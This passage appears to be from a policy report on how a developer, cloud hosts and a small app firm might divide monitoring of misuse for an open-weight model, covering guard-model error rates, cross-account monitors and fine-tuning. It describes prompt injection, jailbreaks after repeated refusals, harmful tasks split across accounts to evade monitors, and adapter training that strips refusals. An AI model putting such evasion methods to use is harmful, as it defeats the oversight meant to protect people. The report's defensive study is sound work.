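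ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, published a version in 2025 that addresses misuse more directly. It compares the model's developer to a car manufacturer, the platform to a dealer or rental company, and the end user to a driver. The platform has to filter content, monitor usage, keep audit logs and prevent its customers from misusing the model. It has these duties partly because it has accepted the developer's terms and must pass them on.

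K3 doesn't fit this comparison well, because Moonshot's public licence has almost no misuse rules for a platform to pass on. ISACA also lists both development platforms and finished AI applications as examples of platforms, so Microsoft, Fireworks and the coding firm could each count as the rental company.

In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang list 15 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to misuse of open models, drawing on a workshop that Partnership on AI held with GitHub in April 2024. They name the model's developer and the application developer as the main actors for monitoring, and give hosting services a secondary role.

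The detailed advice gives hosting services more to do. Services that run models online have more control than those that only offer downloads, so Srikumar and colleagues want them to "directly monitor the usage of hosted models" and enforce their terms. Developers would watch public forums and social media for reports of misuse. This division makes sense because Moonshot can find a post that explains how to get round K3's refusals, while Fireworks can see whether anyone is trying the method.

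Srikumar and colleagues warn that responsibility can fall "through the cracks" when so many organizations are involved. Yet they often name several main actors for the same measure. For example, they expect model developers, hosting services and application developers all to provide channels for reporting incidents. Someone who traced ransomware to the coding assistant could report it to Moonshot, Fireworks or the firm, and each might assume another was dealing with it.

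In the supply-chain section of AI 800-1, NIST assigns roles to eight groups, from companies that supply computing power to members of the public who report misuse. Application developers, for instance, should start from the information that the model's developer shares and then manage the risks of their own product. Fireworks fits several of the groups, but none of them well. If it counts as a supplier of computing power, its main duty would be to protect the weights from theft, which is pointless when anyone can download them. NIST's "model hosting platforms" mostly distribute models, as Hugging Face does, whereas Fireworks runs them for customers.

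The duties that best suit Fireworks are putting safeguards around models that people can use directly, and monitoring and reporting misuse. NIST lists these duties under "distribution platforms", a group that mainly covers app stores. It also says companies "can" take most of these steps, and doesn't name one company responsible for each.

### CoSAI's five layers

The Coalition for Secure AI, or CoSAI, is an industry project run under the standards body OASIS. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), approved on 26 May, is the most detailed of these attempts. It divides an AI system into five layers:

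- AI business and usage: the organization that uses the system sets its rules and follows the laws of its industry.
- AI information: the parties control the data that goes into the system and who may see it.
- AI application: the application developer builds the product and its safety checks.
- AI platform: a provider runs the model and the machines beneath it.
- AI model provider: the developer trains, tests and documents the model.

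CoSAI's central rule is "exactly one accountable party per activity". Its tables may also list another party as "responsible", which usually means that it does the work, and others as only giving support.

An example from CoSAI shows why this could help. An attacker makes a company's chatbot reveal personal data through prompt injection, which means giving the model text that contains instructions meant to take control of it. Normally, the model's developer would blame the chatbot's configuration, the cloud provider would blame its customer, and the application team would blame the model. CoSAI instead asks which controls failed at each layer. The model's developer is responsible for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it. The platform provider is responsible for keeping customers separate, the application developer for letting the chatbot reach the data, and the company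 for deciding which data the chatbot could use.

The same method works for misuse. Suppose an end user gets the coding assistant to write ransomware after 20 refused attempts. Moonshot could examine why K3 eventually complied, Fireworks why no filter stopped the answer, and the firm why nobody noticed the 20 refusals. None of them could avoid examining its own part by proving that another had also made a mistake.

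CoSAI also asks for evidence that each party is doing its job. A platform might supply security audits and its guardrail settings, and a model developer might supply its safety test results. Such evidence would fill some of the gaps in what hosts now publish about their monitoring.

However, adopting the full framework would be a lot of work. CoSAI's plan takes 30 days for assessment, another 90 for implementation and 12 months to reach maturity. It also calls for a governance committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each of the five layers. If a different person filled each role, a ten-person firm would need six of its staff on the committee.

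### CoSAI's tables applied to Kimi K3

The table shows how CoSAI divides five of the activities. It leaves out companies that supply software for AI agents, which have a supporting role in all five.

| Activity | Model provider | Cloud or platform provider | Application developer | End user or organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filtering and moderation | Accountable | Support | Support | Responsible |
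| Model safety and security systems | Accountable | Support | Support | Not involved |
| Fine-tuning and customization | Accountable | Support | Responsible | Support |
| Application safety systems | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
| Computing infrastructure | Support | Accountable | Support | Not involved |

In the K3 example, Moonshot is the model provider, Fireworks and Microsoft are the platform, and the coding firm is the application developer. The businesses that buy the assistant fit the last column best. CoSAI's first row would therefore make Moonshot accountable for content filtering, even though Moonshot never receives K3's traffic on Fireworks. The firm's customers would have to do the filtering, although they can't change any filter outside their own systems. Fireworks and Microsoft, which can filter every request, would only help.

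This row makes more sense for a closed model. When Anthropic or OpenAI serves its own model, it is the model provider and also runs the filters. CoSAI names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and IBM as examples of model providers, and most of them serve at least some of their own models. An open-weight developer, however, can leave the filtering to organizations it has no relationship with.

Moonshot AI may also not be accountable under any contract. Its public licence provides K3 and its output without warranty and disclaims liability for damage. Moonshot might promise more in its agreements with large hosts, but those would not cover small hosts or the coding firm. CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to laws, contracts and companies' own policies, so assigning responsibility to Moonshot would have little force unless one of those supported it.

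The row on fine-tuning has the same weakness. If a tenant trained K3 on thousands of examples that weakened its refusals, CoSAI's table would make Moonshot responsible for a version it had never seen. CoSAI's definition of a model provider partly solves this, because it includes anyone who "significantly" modifies a model for distribution. A company that published its own version of K3 would replace Moonshot in the table, but a tenant that kept an adapter for its own service might not.

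The "AI Model Serving" role in CoSAI's list describes Fireworks's position better. It covers the company that runs the model for others. That company controls access, checks inputs, makes sure nobody has tampered with the model, and monitors outputs for safety. But the responsibility tables have no column for this role. The closest column is the platform provider's, which gives Fireworks only a supporting part in filtering.

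The role description is the better guide for K3, since Fireworks can do these things and Moonshot can't. Moving content filtering to Fireworks would not conflict with CoSAI's general approach, which allows the party responsible for an activity to vary between systems.

The tables also have no row for detecting a malicious customer. The closest row, "usage monitoring and enforcement", covers organizations whose own employees use tools such as ChatGPT. CoSAI wrote mainly for companies that want to use AI safely, and its tables, like the older cloud ones, are built on the assumption that the customer is honest.

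### One monitor or two

CoSAI wants one accountable party per activity to prevent overlaps. Whether overlap is wasteful depends on how much of the same misuse two monitors would catch. Suppose unmonitored misuse of the coding assistant would cause harm worth 100 a year. A monitor that costs 30 a year and catches 60 per cent of the misuse would prevent harm worth 60, for a net benefit of 30.

If a second monitor has the same cost and success rate, and its chance of catching each case doesn't depend on what the first has caught, it finds 60 per cent of the remaining 40. It then prevents harm worth 24 at a cost of 30, so one monitor is better than two by 6.

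The result changes if the monitors are good at finding different kinds of misuse. Let H be the harm, p the share of it that each monitor catches, and q the share that both catch. The second monitor then prevents an additional H(p − q) of harm. In the example above, q is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If both monitors caught exactly the same cases, q would be 0.6 and the second would add nothing. If they overlapped as little as possible, q would be 0.2, because two monitors that each catch 60 per cent must have at least 20 per cent in common. The second would then prevent an additional 40, which is more than its cost. It breaks even when q is 0.3.

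Two general filters on the same K3 prompts, one at Foundry and one at Fireworks, would probably catch many of the same cases, so the second may not be worth its cost. Monitoring by Fireworks and by the coding firm would overlap less, so both could be worth paying for. Fireworks can look for stolen keys and malicious tenants, while the firm can recognize a customer whose requests don't fit the customer's business.

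More severe harm also strengthens the case for a second monitor. If H were 200 instead of 100, the independent monitor would add 48, well above its cost of 30. It breaks even when H is 125. These numbers are invented, and a real comparison would also have to count false alarms, which rise with the number of monitors.

Even when two companies monitor for misuse, it may still be useful to hold one accountable, because each might relax if it expects the other to catch what it misses. If both became careless enough to catch only 37 per cent, together they would catch about 60 per cent. One diligent monitor would catch at least as much at half the price. CoSAI's rule is best read as making one company accountable for each kind of monitoring while others help, since monitoring as a whole is too broad to be a single activity.

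### Whether cloud customers do their share

Cloud companies have used shared responsibility long enough to show how customers respond to it. Google Cloud acknowledges that the model can be hard to understand, because customers need in-depth knowledge of each service they use and its settings. ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility* reports the criticism that the boundaries are too rigid for modern combinations of services and can leave security gaps. Google promotes an alternative called "shared fate", in which the provider does more to protect its customers. Google has an interest in the criticism because it sells cloud services on the basis of shared fate, but events elsewhere support the criticism.

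In spring 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to enter companies' accounts at Snowflake, a cloud data company. Snowflake and Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the thefts, notified about 165 organizations that they might have lost data. The thieves took call and text records for nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers.

Mandiant found no evidence that the thieves had broken into Snowflake's own systems. The accounts they entered did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and some of the passwords had been stolen years earlier and never changed. The usual cloud division of work makes customers responsible for accounts and access, so Snowflake could argue that it had done its share. But until July 2024, customers' administrators lacked a simple setting for requiring a second proof from every user, which made that responsibility harder to meet. That October,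 Snowflake began requiring a second proof by default for people who signed in to new accounts with a password.

The 165 organizations were fewer than 2 per cent of Snowflake's customers, and the number doesn't show how many others had left the same gap open. Older evidence suggests that such neglect was common. Microsoft reported in 2020 that only 11 per cent of its business users had a second proof of identity switched on in January of that year.

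AWS customers similarly kept exposing private files in S3 by misconfiguring their storage, even though AWS's table of responsibilities assigned those settings to them. In April 2023, AWS began blocking public access by default for all new storage areas. Customers can still make files public, but they can no longer do so by overlooking a setting.

The coding firm's access key is much like a Snowflake password, and many small firms won't replace keys regularly or restrict which servers can use them unless the service makes it easy. Microsoft could apply a low spending limit by default, as it does with its guardrail, and prompt customers to replace old keys.

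This record supports dividing the work, provided small customers get few duties and safe defaults. It is weaker evidence about misuse, because the Snowflake customers wanted to keep the thieves out. Better defaults would help a careless but honest tenant, whereas a malicious tenant would switch them off.

### Dividing the work on Kimi K3

The allocation below is a proposal that does not appear in any of the published frameworks. It applies CoSAI's one-party rule to narrower tasks and assigns each task to a company that can do it. "The firm" is the small company that sells the coding assistant.

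| Task | Accountable party | Helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Test K3 before release and publish the results | Moonshot | Outside testers |
| Publish a corrected model after a serious flaw comes to light | Moonshot | Fireworks and other hosts report flaws |
| Serve an authentic copy of K3 and install corrected versions | Fireworks | Moonshot supplies reference tests |
| Filter prompts and outputs | Fireworks | Microsoft runs its guardrail; Moonshot could supply a guard model |
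| Look for misuse across many requests and tenants | Fireworks | Microsoft shares account data; the firm explains unusual traffic |
| Check who the tenant is and what it plans to do | Microsoft | The firm supplies the information |
| Keep the access key secret | The firm | Microsoft provides safe defaults |
| Notice unusual use of a key and cancel it | Microsoft | Fireworks and the firm report suspicions |
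| Monitor end users and close their accounts | The firm | Fireworks sends alerts; a specialist could review them |
| Test a customized version before using it | The firm, if it customizes K3 | Fireworks runs tests; Moonshot advises |
| Suspend the tenant | Microsoft | Fireworks can block traffic in an emergency |
| Coordinate an incident that involves several companies | Microsoft | All the others |

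Filtering is the hardest task to assign because Microsoft already runs a guardrail. The proposal gives it to Fireworks because Fireworks also sells K3 directly, and Microsoft's guardrail on Foundry doesn't cover those customers. Fireworks doesn't need to add a second filter to Foundry's traffic. It could confirm that Microsoft's guardrail is on, test it regularly, and run its own filter for direct customers.

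Microsoft gets the tasks that depend on the account, because it can usually tell whether a customer is new and contact them. Fireworks might notice an attack first, but it would know less about whom to contact. If the firm bought K3 directly from Fireworks, Fireworks would take over all of Microsoft's tasks.

The firm has two regular tasks, which a small staff can manage with some outside help, and a third if it customizes K3. If the firm turned out to be a fraud ring, Microsoft's identity checks and Fireworks's search for patterns would be the backup, because neither relies on what the firm says about its own users.

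The companies' current terms do not support this division. Microsoft would have to accept duties for a product it now labels as another company's, and the firm is too small to negotiate them. Microsoft and Fireworks could write most of the table into their agreement and publish those terms for customers.

It would be harder to ensure that Moonshot does its two tasks. K3's licence exempts customers of Moonshot's "certified inference partners" from some of its commercial conditions, so Moonshot evidently plans to have formal agreements with some hosts. Those hosts could ask for test results and quick corrections in return for selling the model. A host without such an agreement would have no contractual right to either. If Moonshot left a serious flaw uncorrected, the host could try to filter out the dangerous requests or stop serving K3.

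## Which party can detect misuse

A host filtering requests to K3 often can't tell from the text alone which ones are dangerous, because a request for attack code may come from a criminal or a security tester. The account's earlier requests, similar requests from other accounts and the identity of the person asking can all help, but no company in the K3 example has all of that information.

### Checking one request at a time

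The simplest method is to run a guard model on each prompt, each answer or both. Microsoft, Fireworks and the coding firm can all do this because the text passes through their systems, but Moonshot can't.

A guard model can miss harmful text or flag harmless text. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models, and only a few kept both kinds of error low. The ShieldGemma models, for instance, blocked a lot of safe content. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better-balanced models, missed 9.58 per cent of harmful prompts and flagged 9.11 per cent of safe ones. But even its F1 score, which is out of 100 and falls as either kind of error increases, dropped to about 30 when it judged answers to one type of attack prompt.

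*Exstill* (2026) reports even more false alarms in a test on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. Two Qwen3Guard models and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, a free guard model that a small tenant might choose, flagged between 17.8 and 29.2 per cent of harmless content. The team's own guard flagged 9.8 per cent. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), however, reports much lower false-alarm rates of 0.01 and 0.04 per cent for a guard built into two language models, and similar rates for the best Qwen3Guard versions in its comparison.

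The test material probably explains much of this difference. SingProbe had the models answer questions from five supposedly harmless datasets and then checked the answers, whereas guard benchmarks often include innocent questions that sound dangerous. A host can't learn its own false-alarm rate from a published score, so it has to measure the rate on its own traffic.

Fireworks has an advantage because it runs the model and can therefore use detectors that work inside it. SingProbe is one such detector. Another is the first stage of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which Anthropic developed for its own models. This stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal numbers. When the probe finds something suspicious, a stronger classifier examines the prompt and answer together. Of the four versions Anthropic compared, this two-stage system was the hardest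 for human testers to break and needed the least computation.

Fireworks could train a probe for K3, or Moonshot could publish one with the weights. Microsoft and the coding firm see only text, so they would have to run a separate classifier. A probe can save a lot of computing. Anthropic reports that its first set of classifiers needed 23.7 per cent more computing, while its newer system needs about 1 per cent more. On the coding firm's monthly bill of $412, those increases would add about $98 and $4 respectively.

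### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a host handles ten million requests a day from 2,000 tenants, and 1,000 of the requests are harmful. Its filter catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others. The filter therefore flags 900 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its flags are correct. The average tenant gets 25 false alarms a day and one correct flag about every two days.

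Most of the flags are wrong because only one request in 10,000 is harmful. In the table, the detection rate stays at 90 per cent and only the false-alarm rate changes.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are right | False alarms per tenant per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.11% (PolyGuard-8B on benchmark prompts) | about 911,000 | 0.1% | 455 |
| 0.5% (the example) | about 50,000 | 1.8% | 25 |
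| 0.05% (refusals by Anthropic's newer system in production) | about 5,000 | 15% | 2.5 |
| 0.01% (SingProbe's lower figure) | about 1,000 | 47% | 0.5 |

These rates come from different tests, so the table doesn't rank the products. The production figure also counts every refusal, including the correct ones.

If the host automatically blocks whatever the filter flags, it refuses one honest request in 200, which customers might tolerate. But if people have to read the flagged requests, 50,900 flags a day at a minute each take about 850 hours, which requires more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts.

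If the tenants divided the same work among themselves, each would spend about 25 minutes a day on it. An honest tenant may also need less than a minute per flag, because it knows its customers. The host could therefore run the filter and send the flags to tenants for review, but a malicious tenant would dismiss its own flags.

A second automated check can remove many of the false alarms first. If it keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and only 5 per cent of the false ones, 810 correct flags and 2,500 false ones remain, so about a quarter of the remaining flags are correct. A second model that costs 50 times as much per request as the first would add only about a quarter to the total cost of filtering, because it runs on one request in 200. It would remove fewer false alarms if both models made the same mistakes, as they might with security questions.

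### Patterns in one account

A weak filter becomes more useful when the host counts flags by account. Suppose 20 malicious tenants send all 1,000 harmful requests, 50 each. Each of these tenants gets about 70 flags a day, while an honest tenant gets 25. If false alarms are random and tenants are otherwise alike, very few honest tenants will get more than 40.

Real tenants differ, and a security consultancy could easily get hundreds of false alarms a day. The host should compare each tenant's current traffic with its past traffic and its stated business. Fireworks has the traffic, and Microsoft has whatever the tenant declared at sign-up. A sudden rise in flags or volume may also reveal a stolen key, and neither company needs to store prompts to notice it.

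Counting by tenant fails when the harmful requests come from a few customers of many honest tenants. If every tenant has one harmful request every two days, all the totals look normal. The coding firm can do better because it can count by customer. If it has 50 customers who each send 100 requests a day, each gets an average of one false alarm every two days, while a customer who sends ten harmful requests in a day gets about nine flags.

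Some misuse consists of requests that each look innocent. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested whether monitors could recognize such misuse within a single conversation. They used 583 harmless tasks and 582 harmful ones, each of which other researchers had divided into three to thirteen harmless-looking requests. A language model played an assistant that carried out the requests with simulated tools.

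Pramod and colleagues let each monitor flag up to 10 per cent of the harmless conversations. Within that limit, a monitor that read only the assistant's current message caught 78 per cent of the harmful tasks, and one that read the whole conversation caught 96 per cent. The monitors did much worse on timing, for which they got credit only if the first flag came between the assistant's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The best monitor met this standard half the time, and nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

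A 10 per cent false-alarm rate is also far too high for a large host. If the ten million requests formed a million conversations, the monitor would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them a day. The benchmark is artificial, since a single model wrote all the assistant's messages and tool results. Pramod and colleagues caution that a good score doesn't show how well a monitor would catch someone trying to evade it.

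Pramod and colleagues also found that most monitors flagged between 28 and 48 per cent of conversations in which the assistant refused at the first harmful step. They count these flags as mistakes. But the flags may be useful to a host looking for malicious accounts, because a customer who gets 20 refusals in an hour deserves attention even if K3 never complies.

Detection also depends on what the monitor judges. In a prompt injection attack, the harmful instruction may come from a web page or file that an innocent customer asked the assistant to read. Monitors that looked for harmful intent across the conversation detected these attacks little better than chance. A monitor that judged the assistant's own actions caught 99.7 per cent of them within the same limit on false alarms. Fireworks and the coding firm can both see what K3 proposes to do, but only the firm can see what its software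 then does.

Ordinary guard models often misjudge assistants that take many steps. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Guard judged 55 per cent of complete runs correctly, averaged over three benchmarks, while GPT-5.4 judged 83 per cent correctly. A host that wants to monitor coding assistants will probably need a larger or more specialized model for the suspicious cases.

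### Blocking one user instead of the whole tenant

The coding firm could help Fireworks count flags by customer without revealing names. It would run each customer's email address through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same string of characters and is hard to reverse. It would then attach that string to each of the customer's requests. If requests with the same string drew nine flags in a day, Fireworks could block that string and tell the firm, which could look up the customer in its own records.

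OpenAI already has such a system for its own models. Its *Safety best practices* recommends an optional "safety identifier" for each user, which is a hash of the username or email address, or a session ID for people who haven't logged in. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI may first delay an answer while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that the user broke its rules, it blocks the identifier from all its models. If the tenant doesn't send identifiers and high-risk requests continue, OpenAI emails the tenant a warning and, usually after seven days, cuts off the whole organization's access to the model.

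OpenAI currently blocks identifiers over risky biology or chemistry, so it may not act on fraud or malware in the same way. It can't unblock an identifier after a mistake, and it relies on the tenant to stop a blocked user from opening a new account. A malicious tenant could defeat the system by inventing a new identifier for every request, so the host has to count by tenant as well.

Among companies that sell open-weight models, OpenRouter comes closest to offering this. In its *User Tracking* guide, the company invites tenants to send a stable identifier for each end user. When a host requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends the host a hash computed partly from that identifier. If the tenant sends no identifier, all its users share one identity, and a block on one of them can affect the whole account. But OpenRouter doesn't list the hosts that require an identity, so a K3 tenant can't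 tell from the guide whether its host would use one.

Vercel, which also passes requests to AI providers, has a similar feature. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models as receiving the identifier and names no independent host of open-weight models. Fireworks's sample code for Foundry has no field for an identifier either. The feature would take fairly little work to add, since Fireworks would only need to keep a count of flags for each string.

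### Patterns across accounts

Somebody can also split a harmful task across several accounts, so that neither the tenants nor a monitor that reads one conversation at a time sees enough to recognize the misuse. In one case, attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets and presented each piece of work as a small, innocent task. Anthropic uncovered the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of a person who gets a remote job under a false identity, which an AI provider could detect only by looking at many users' requests together.

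In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar requests as they arrive. A small language model first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the centres of existing groups. The request joins the most similar group, or starts a new one if none is similar enough.

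When a group contains enough suspicious requests from different sessions, another language model reviews the most suspicious ones together to judge whether they belong to one attack. A single very suspicious request can also trigger this review. Grouping keeps the work manageable because the system compares each new request with M groups instead of all N past requests. With d numbers in each embedding, this takes about d × M operations instead of d × N. About 99 per cent of requests had almost no extra delay.

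The team hid simulated hacking campaigns among harmless conversations from public collections and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 per cent of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75 per cent at a similar false-alarm rate.

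With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66 per cent of the harmful conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent, against 55 per cent for the ordinary monitor. This was a smaller advantage than in the other test. The earlier example has 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, which is much harder than either test, so a large host should expect worse results.

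Six people who could see how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking it. Their attempts helped the team improve it and unexpectedly showed that it could group variations of the same prompt, which people trying to jailbreak the model reused from one account to the next. Brown and colleagues still conclude that a determined attacker can hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

In the K3 example, only Fireworks and Microsoft could run such a monitor. Fireworks can compare its Foundry tenants with its direct customers, while Microsoft can compare K3 traffic with traffic to other models on Foundry. The coding firm sees only its own customers. If an attacker also has an account at Together AI, nobody sees the whole pattern unless the hosts share warnings, as members of Lantern do about child exploitation.

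The method also raises a confidentiality problem, because the second model has to read several tenants' prompts together. A host that has promised to keep tenants' records apart, as DigitalOcean does with Signals, would have to change that promise or find another method.

### Identity checks

Identity checks can show that two accounts with different names belong to the same person, and can make it harder for someone to return after a ban. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that monitoring across accounts needs extra support, such as a reliable way to link identities or a cost for creating new ones.

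Microsoft holds the tenants' details and the coding firm holds its customers', so Fireworks needs information from them to link accounts. If Microsoft told Fireworks that three tenants had the same payment card, without naming the owner, Fireworks could examine their traffic as if it came from one account.

Identity checks are weak evidence of what a person intends to do. If a criminal uses someone else's documents or a stolen key, the checks identify the wrong person. They work best when combined with the traffic patterns that Fireworks can see. A new tenant with an unverified address and 70 flags a day is more suspicious than an established security company with the same number.

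### Detection without stored prompts

Under zero data retention, a host mainly loses the ability to review past traffic. If Fireworks learns today that a certain kind of prompt gets K3 to write ransomware, it can add the prompt to its filter, but it can't search last month's traffic to see who has already used it. It also can't improve the filter by reading its false alarms and missed cases. Brown and colleagues' monitor would lose much of its value too, because its second stage reads earlier prompts.

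A host can still filter live traffic and keep the results. Anthropic discards prompts and answers under its zero-retention agreements but keeps the output of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules. Fireworks could similarly record the time, the tenant, the type of harm and a score from 1 to 10. It could then notice an account with 70 flags a day without knowing what anyone had written.

Such records support a warning better than a suspension, because Fireworks would have no text to check the 70 flags against if the coding firm disputed them. If the firm was innocent, it might be able to show this with prompts from its own logs, but a malicious tenant could claim to have kept no logs.

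### Monitoring logs that the customer holds

OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to recover some of this ability for customers who want zero retention. Both plan to use software to examine requests over time while the customer controls the stored text.

OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. The customer can keep prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the type of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. The customer may then share the text to appeal or to help an investigation.

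OpenAI's one exception is for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps so that staff can review and report them as US law requires.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company introduced 30-day storage for Fable 5 because sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. Stolen customer credentials are also hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. Under the new system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the records in their own Amazon, Microsoft or Google storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, and send any flags directly to the customer.

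This system suits a large bank, whose security staff already investigate alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A ten-person coding firm would struggle to do that, as it would with any other monitoring tool. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage.

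A malicious customer poses a greater problem. Anthropic's announcement doesn't make clear whether the company would also receive a signal when the system flags something. An alert that goes only to a fraud ring is worthless. OpenAI's design is better in this respect because OpenAI learns the type and severity of the misuse. In either design, a dishonest customer might try to delete or alter records in its own storage, so the provider would need a way to check that the records were complete.

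Keeping the text in customer-held storage also doesn't hide it from the provider's software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, written soon after OpenAI's preview, notes that the software has to decrypt and read the text wherever it is stored. Neither company had then explained how this would work, published its criteria for flagging an account or released an independent audit. OpenAI planned to publish a technical paper and start introducing its system in September.

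Anthropic is introducing its system in stages. On Bedrock, AWS gives eligible customers zero retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will store their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, and it plans to let them use their own storage and encryption keys.

No host appears to have applied such a design to open-weight models. Both systems are for the companies' own closed models, and AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models even from the storage of flagged traffic. But the method doesn't require a closed model. The coding firm could keep 30 days of K3 traffic in its Azure storage, and Fireworks could scan it and receive only the type and severity of each alert. Somebody would have to pay for the scanning, and no developer requires Fireworks to do it.

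### What NIST found missing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) lists the gaps that emerged. One was the question of who should monitor. Participants also asked who was responsible for fixing problems and who could act on what a monitor found.

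Participants in a study by Rao and colleagues reported that many organizations did not check for violations of their own terms, even though people can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material. The researchers also found that monitoring tools lacked trusted standards and that companies had no agreed way to share information about incidents. Monitoring was expensive, and qualified staff were hard to find. One participant doubted that customers would pay extra for monitoring.

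The list of problems draws on workshop opinions and findings from other people's papers, and Rao and colleagues did not measure how common each problem was. Hosts may also have had little influence on the list, since only about 24 of the 157 participants at the largest workshop said they worked for computing providers or model-hosting platforms, while about 84 were academic researchers.

In several of the gaps, one company has information that another needs. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work finding that developers, hosts and other providers each have only partial information, and that privacy promises to business customers may prevent them from sharing logs. In the K3 example, the companies could avoid part of this problem if Fireworks sent the coding firm only an end user's scrambled identifier, the time and the type of harm. The firm could then find the conversation in its own records.

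Participants also described open-weight models as harder to monitor than closed ones and impossible to withdraw. That is true of copies people run on their own machines. But on a shared endpoint, Fireworks can observe K3's traffic much as OpenAI observes traffic to its own models, and can run the same kinds of classifiers.

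## Who keeps safety training intact when tenants customize the model

A host's filter works alongside the refusals the developer trained into the model. A tenant that customizes K3 can weaken those refusals, often without meaning to, and Moonshot's test results then no longer apply to the model the tenant's customers use. Suppose the coding firm wants K3 to write code in a particular style and buys adapter training directly from Fireworks. Moonshot, Fireworks and the firm could each do something to keep the refusals working.

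### One base model, many adapters

Training an adapter changes only its small matrices, A and B, not K3's own weights, W. A small training run on K3, with about 860,000 tokens, costs about $65 and takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to Fireworks AI.

When requests for several adapters arrive together, the host computes the shared part, Wx, in one batch and adds each tenant's BAx separately (*InfiniLoRA*, 2026). *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presented an early system of this kind. It handled 12 times as much multi-adapter work as existing systems on the same hardware and added only two milliseconds per token.

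No tenant's training changes the shared weights W, so an adapter that removes refusals affects only the requests that use it. Tenants can still affect one another in ways that don't change what K3 refuses. Large adapters can slow down other tenants' requests, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) warns that prompts can leak if a host shares cached text between customers.

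### How harmless training data weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a customer could accidentally damage a model's refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary questions and answers. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and they measured the share that scored 5, the most harmful.

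One pass of training on the Alpaca dataset raised that share from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2. Training on another dataset, Dolly, raised it to 23.9 and 12.1 per cent respectively. Refusals weakened most consistently in a few categories, including malware and fraud, which matter most for a coding assistant.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with adapters. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

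| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful requests answered | Llama 3.1 8B: knowledge score | Qwen2.5 7B: harmful requests answered | Qwen2.5 7B: knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| Adapter, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| Adapter, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

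Full fine-tuning weakened refusals the most, but it also damaged the models in general. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama did little better than random guessing on the four-choice knowledge test, so a firm would probably notice a problem. The adapter trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying in practice. Llama kept nearly all its knowledge but answered seven times as many harmful requests as before, so a firm that tested only the quality of its product could easily miss the change in refusals.

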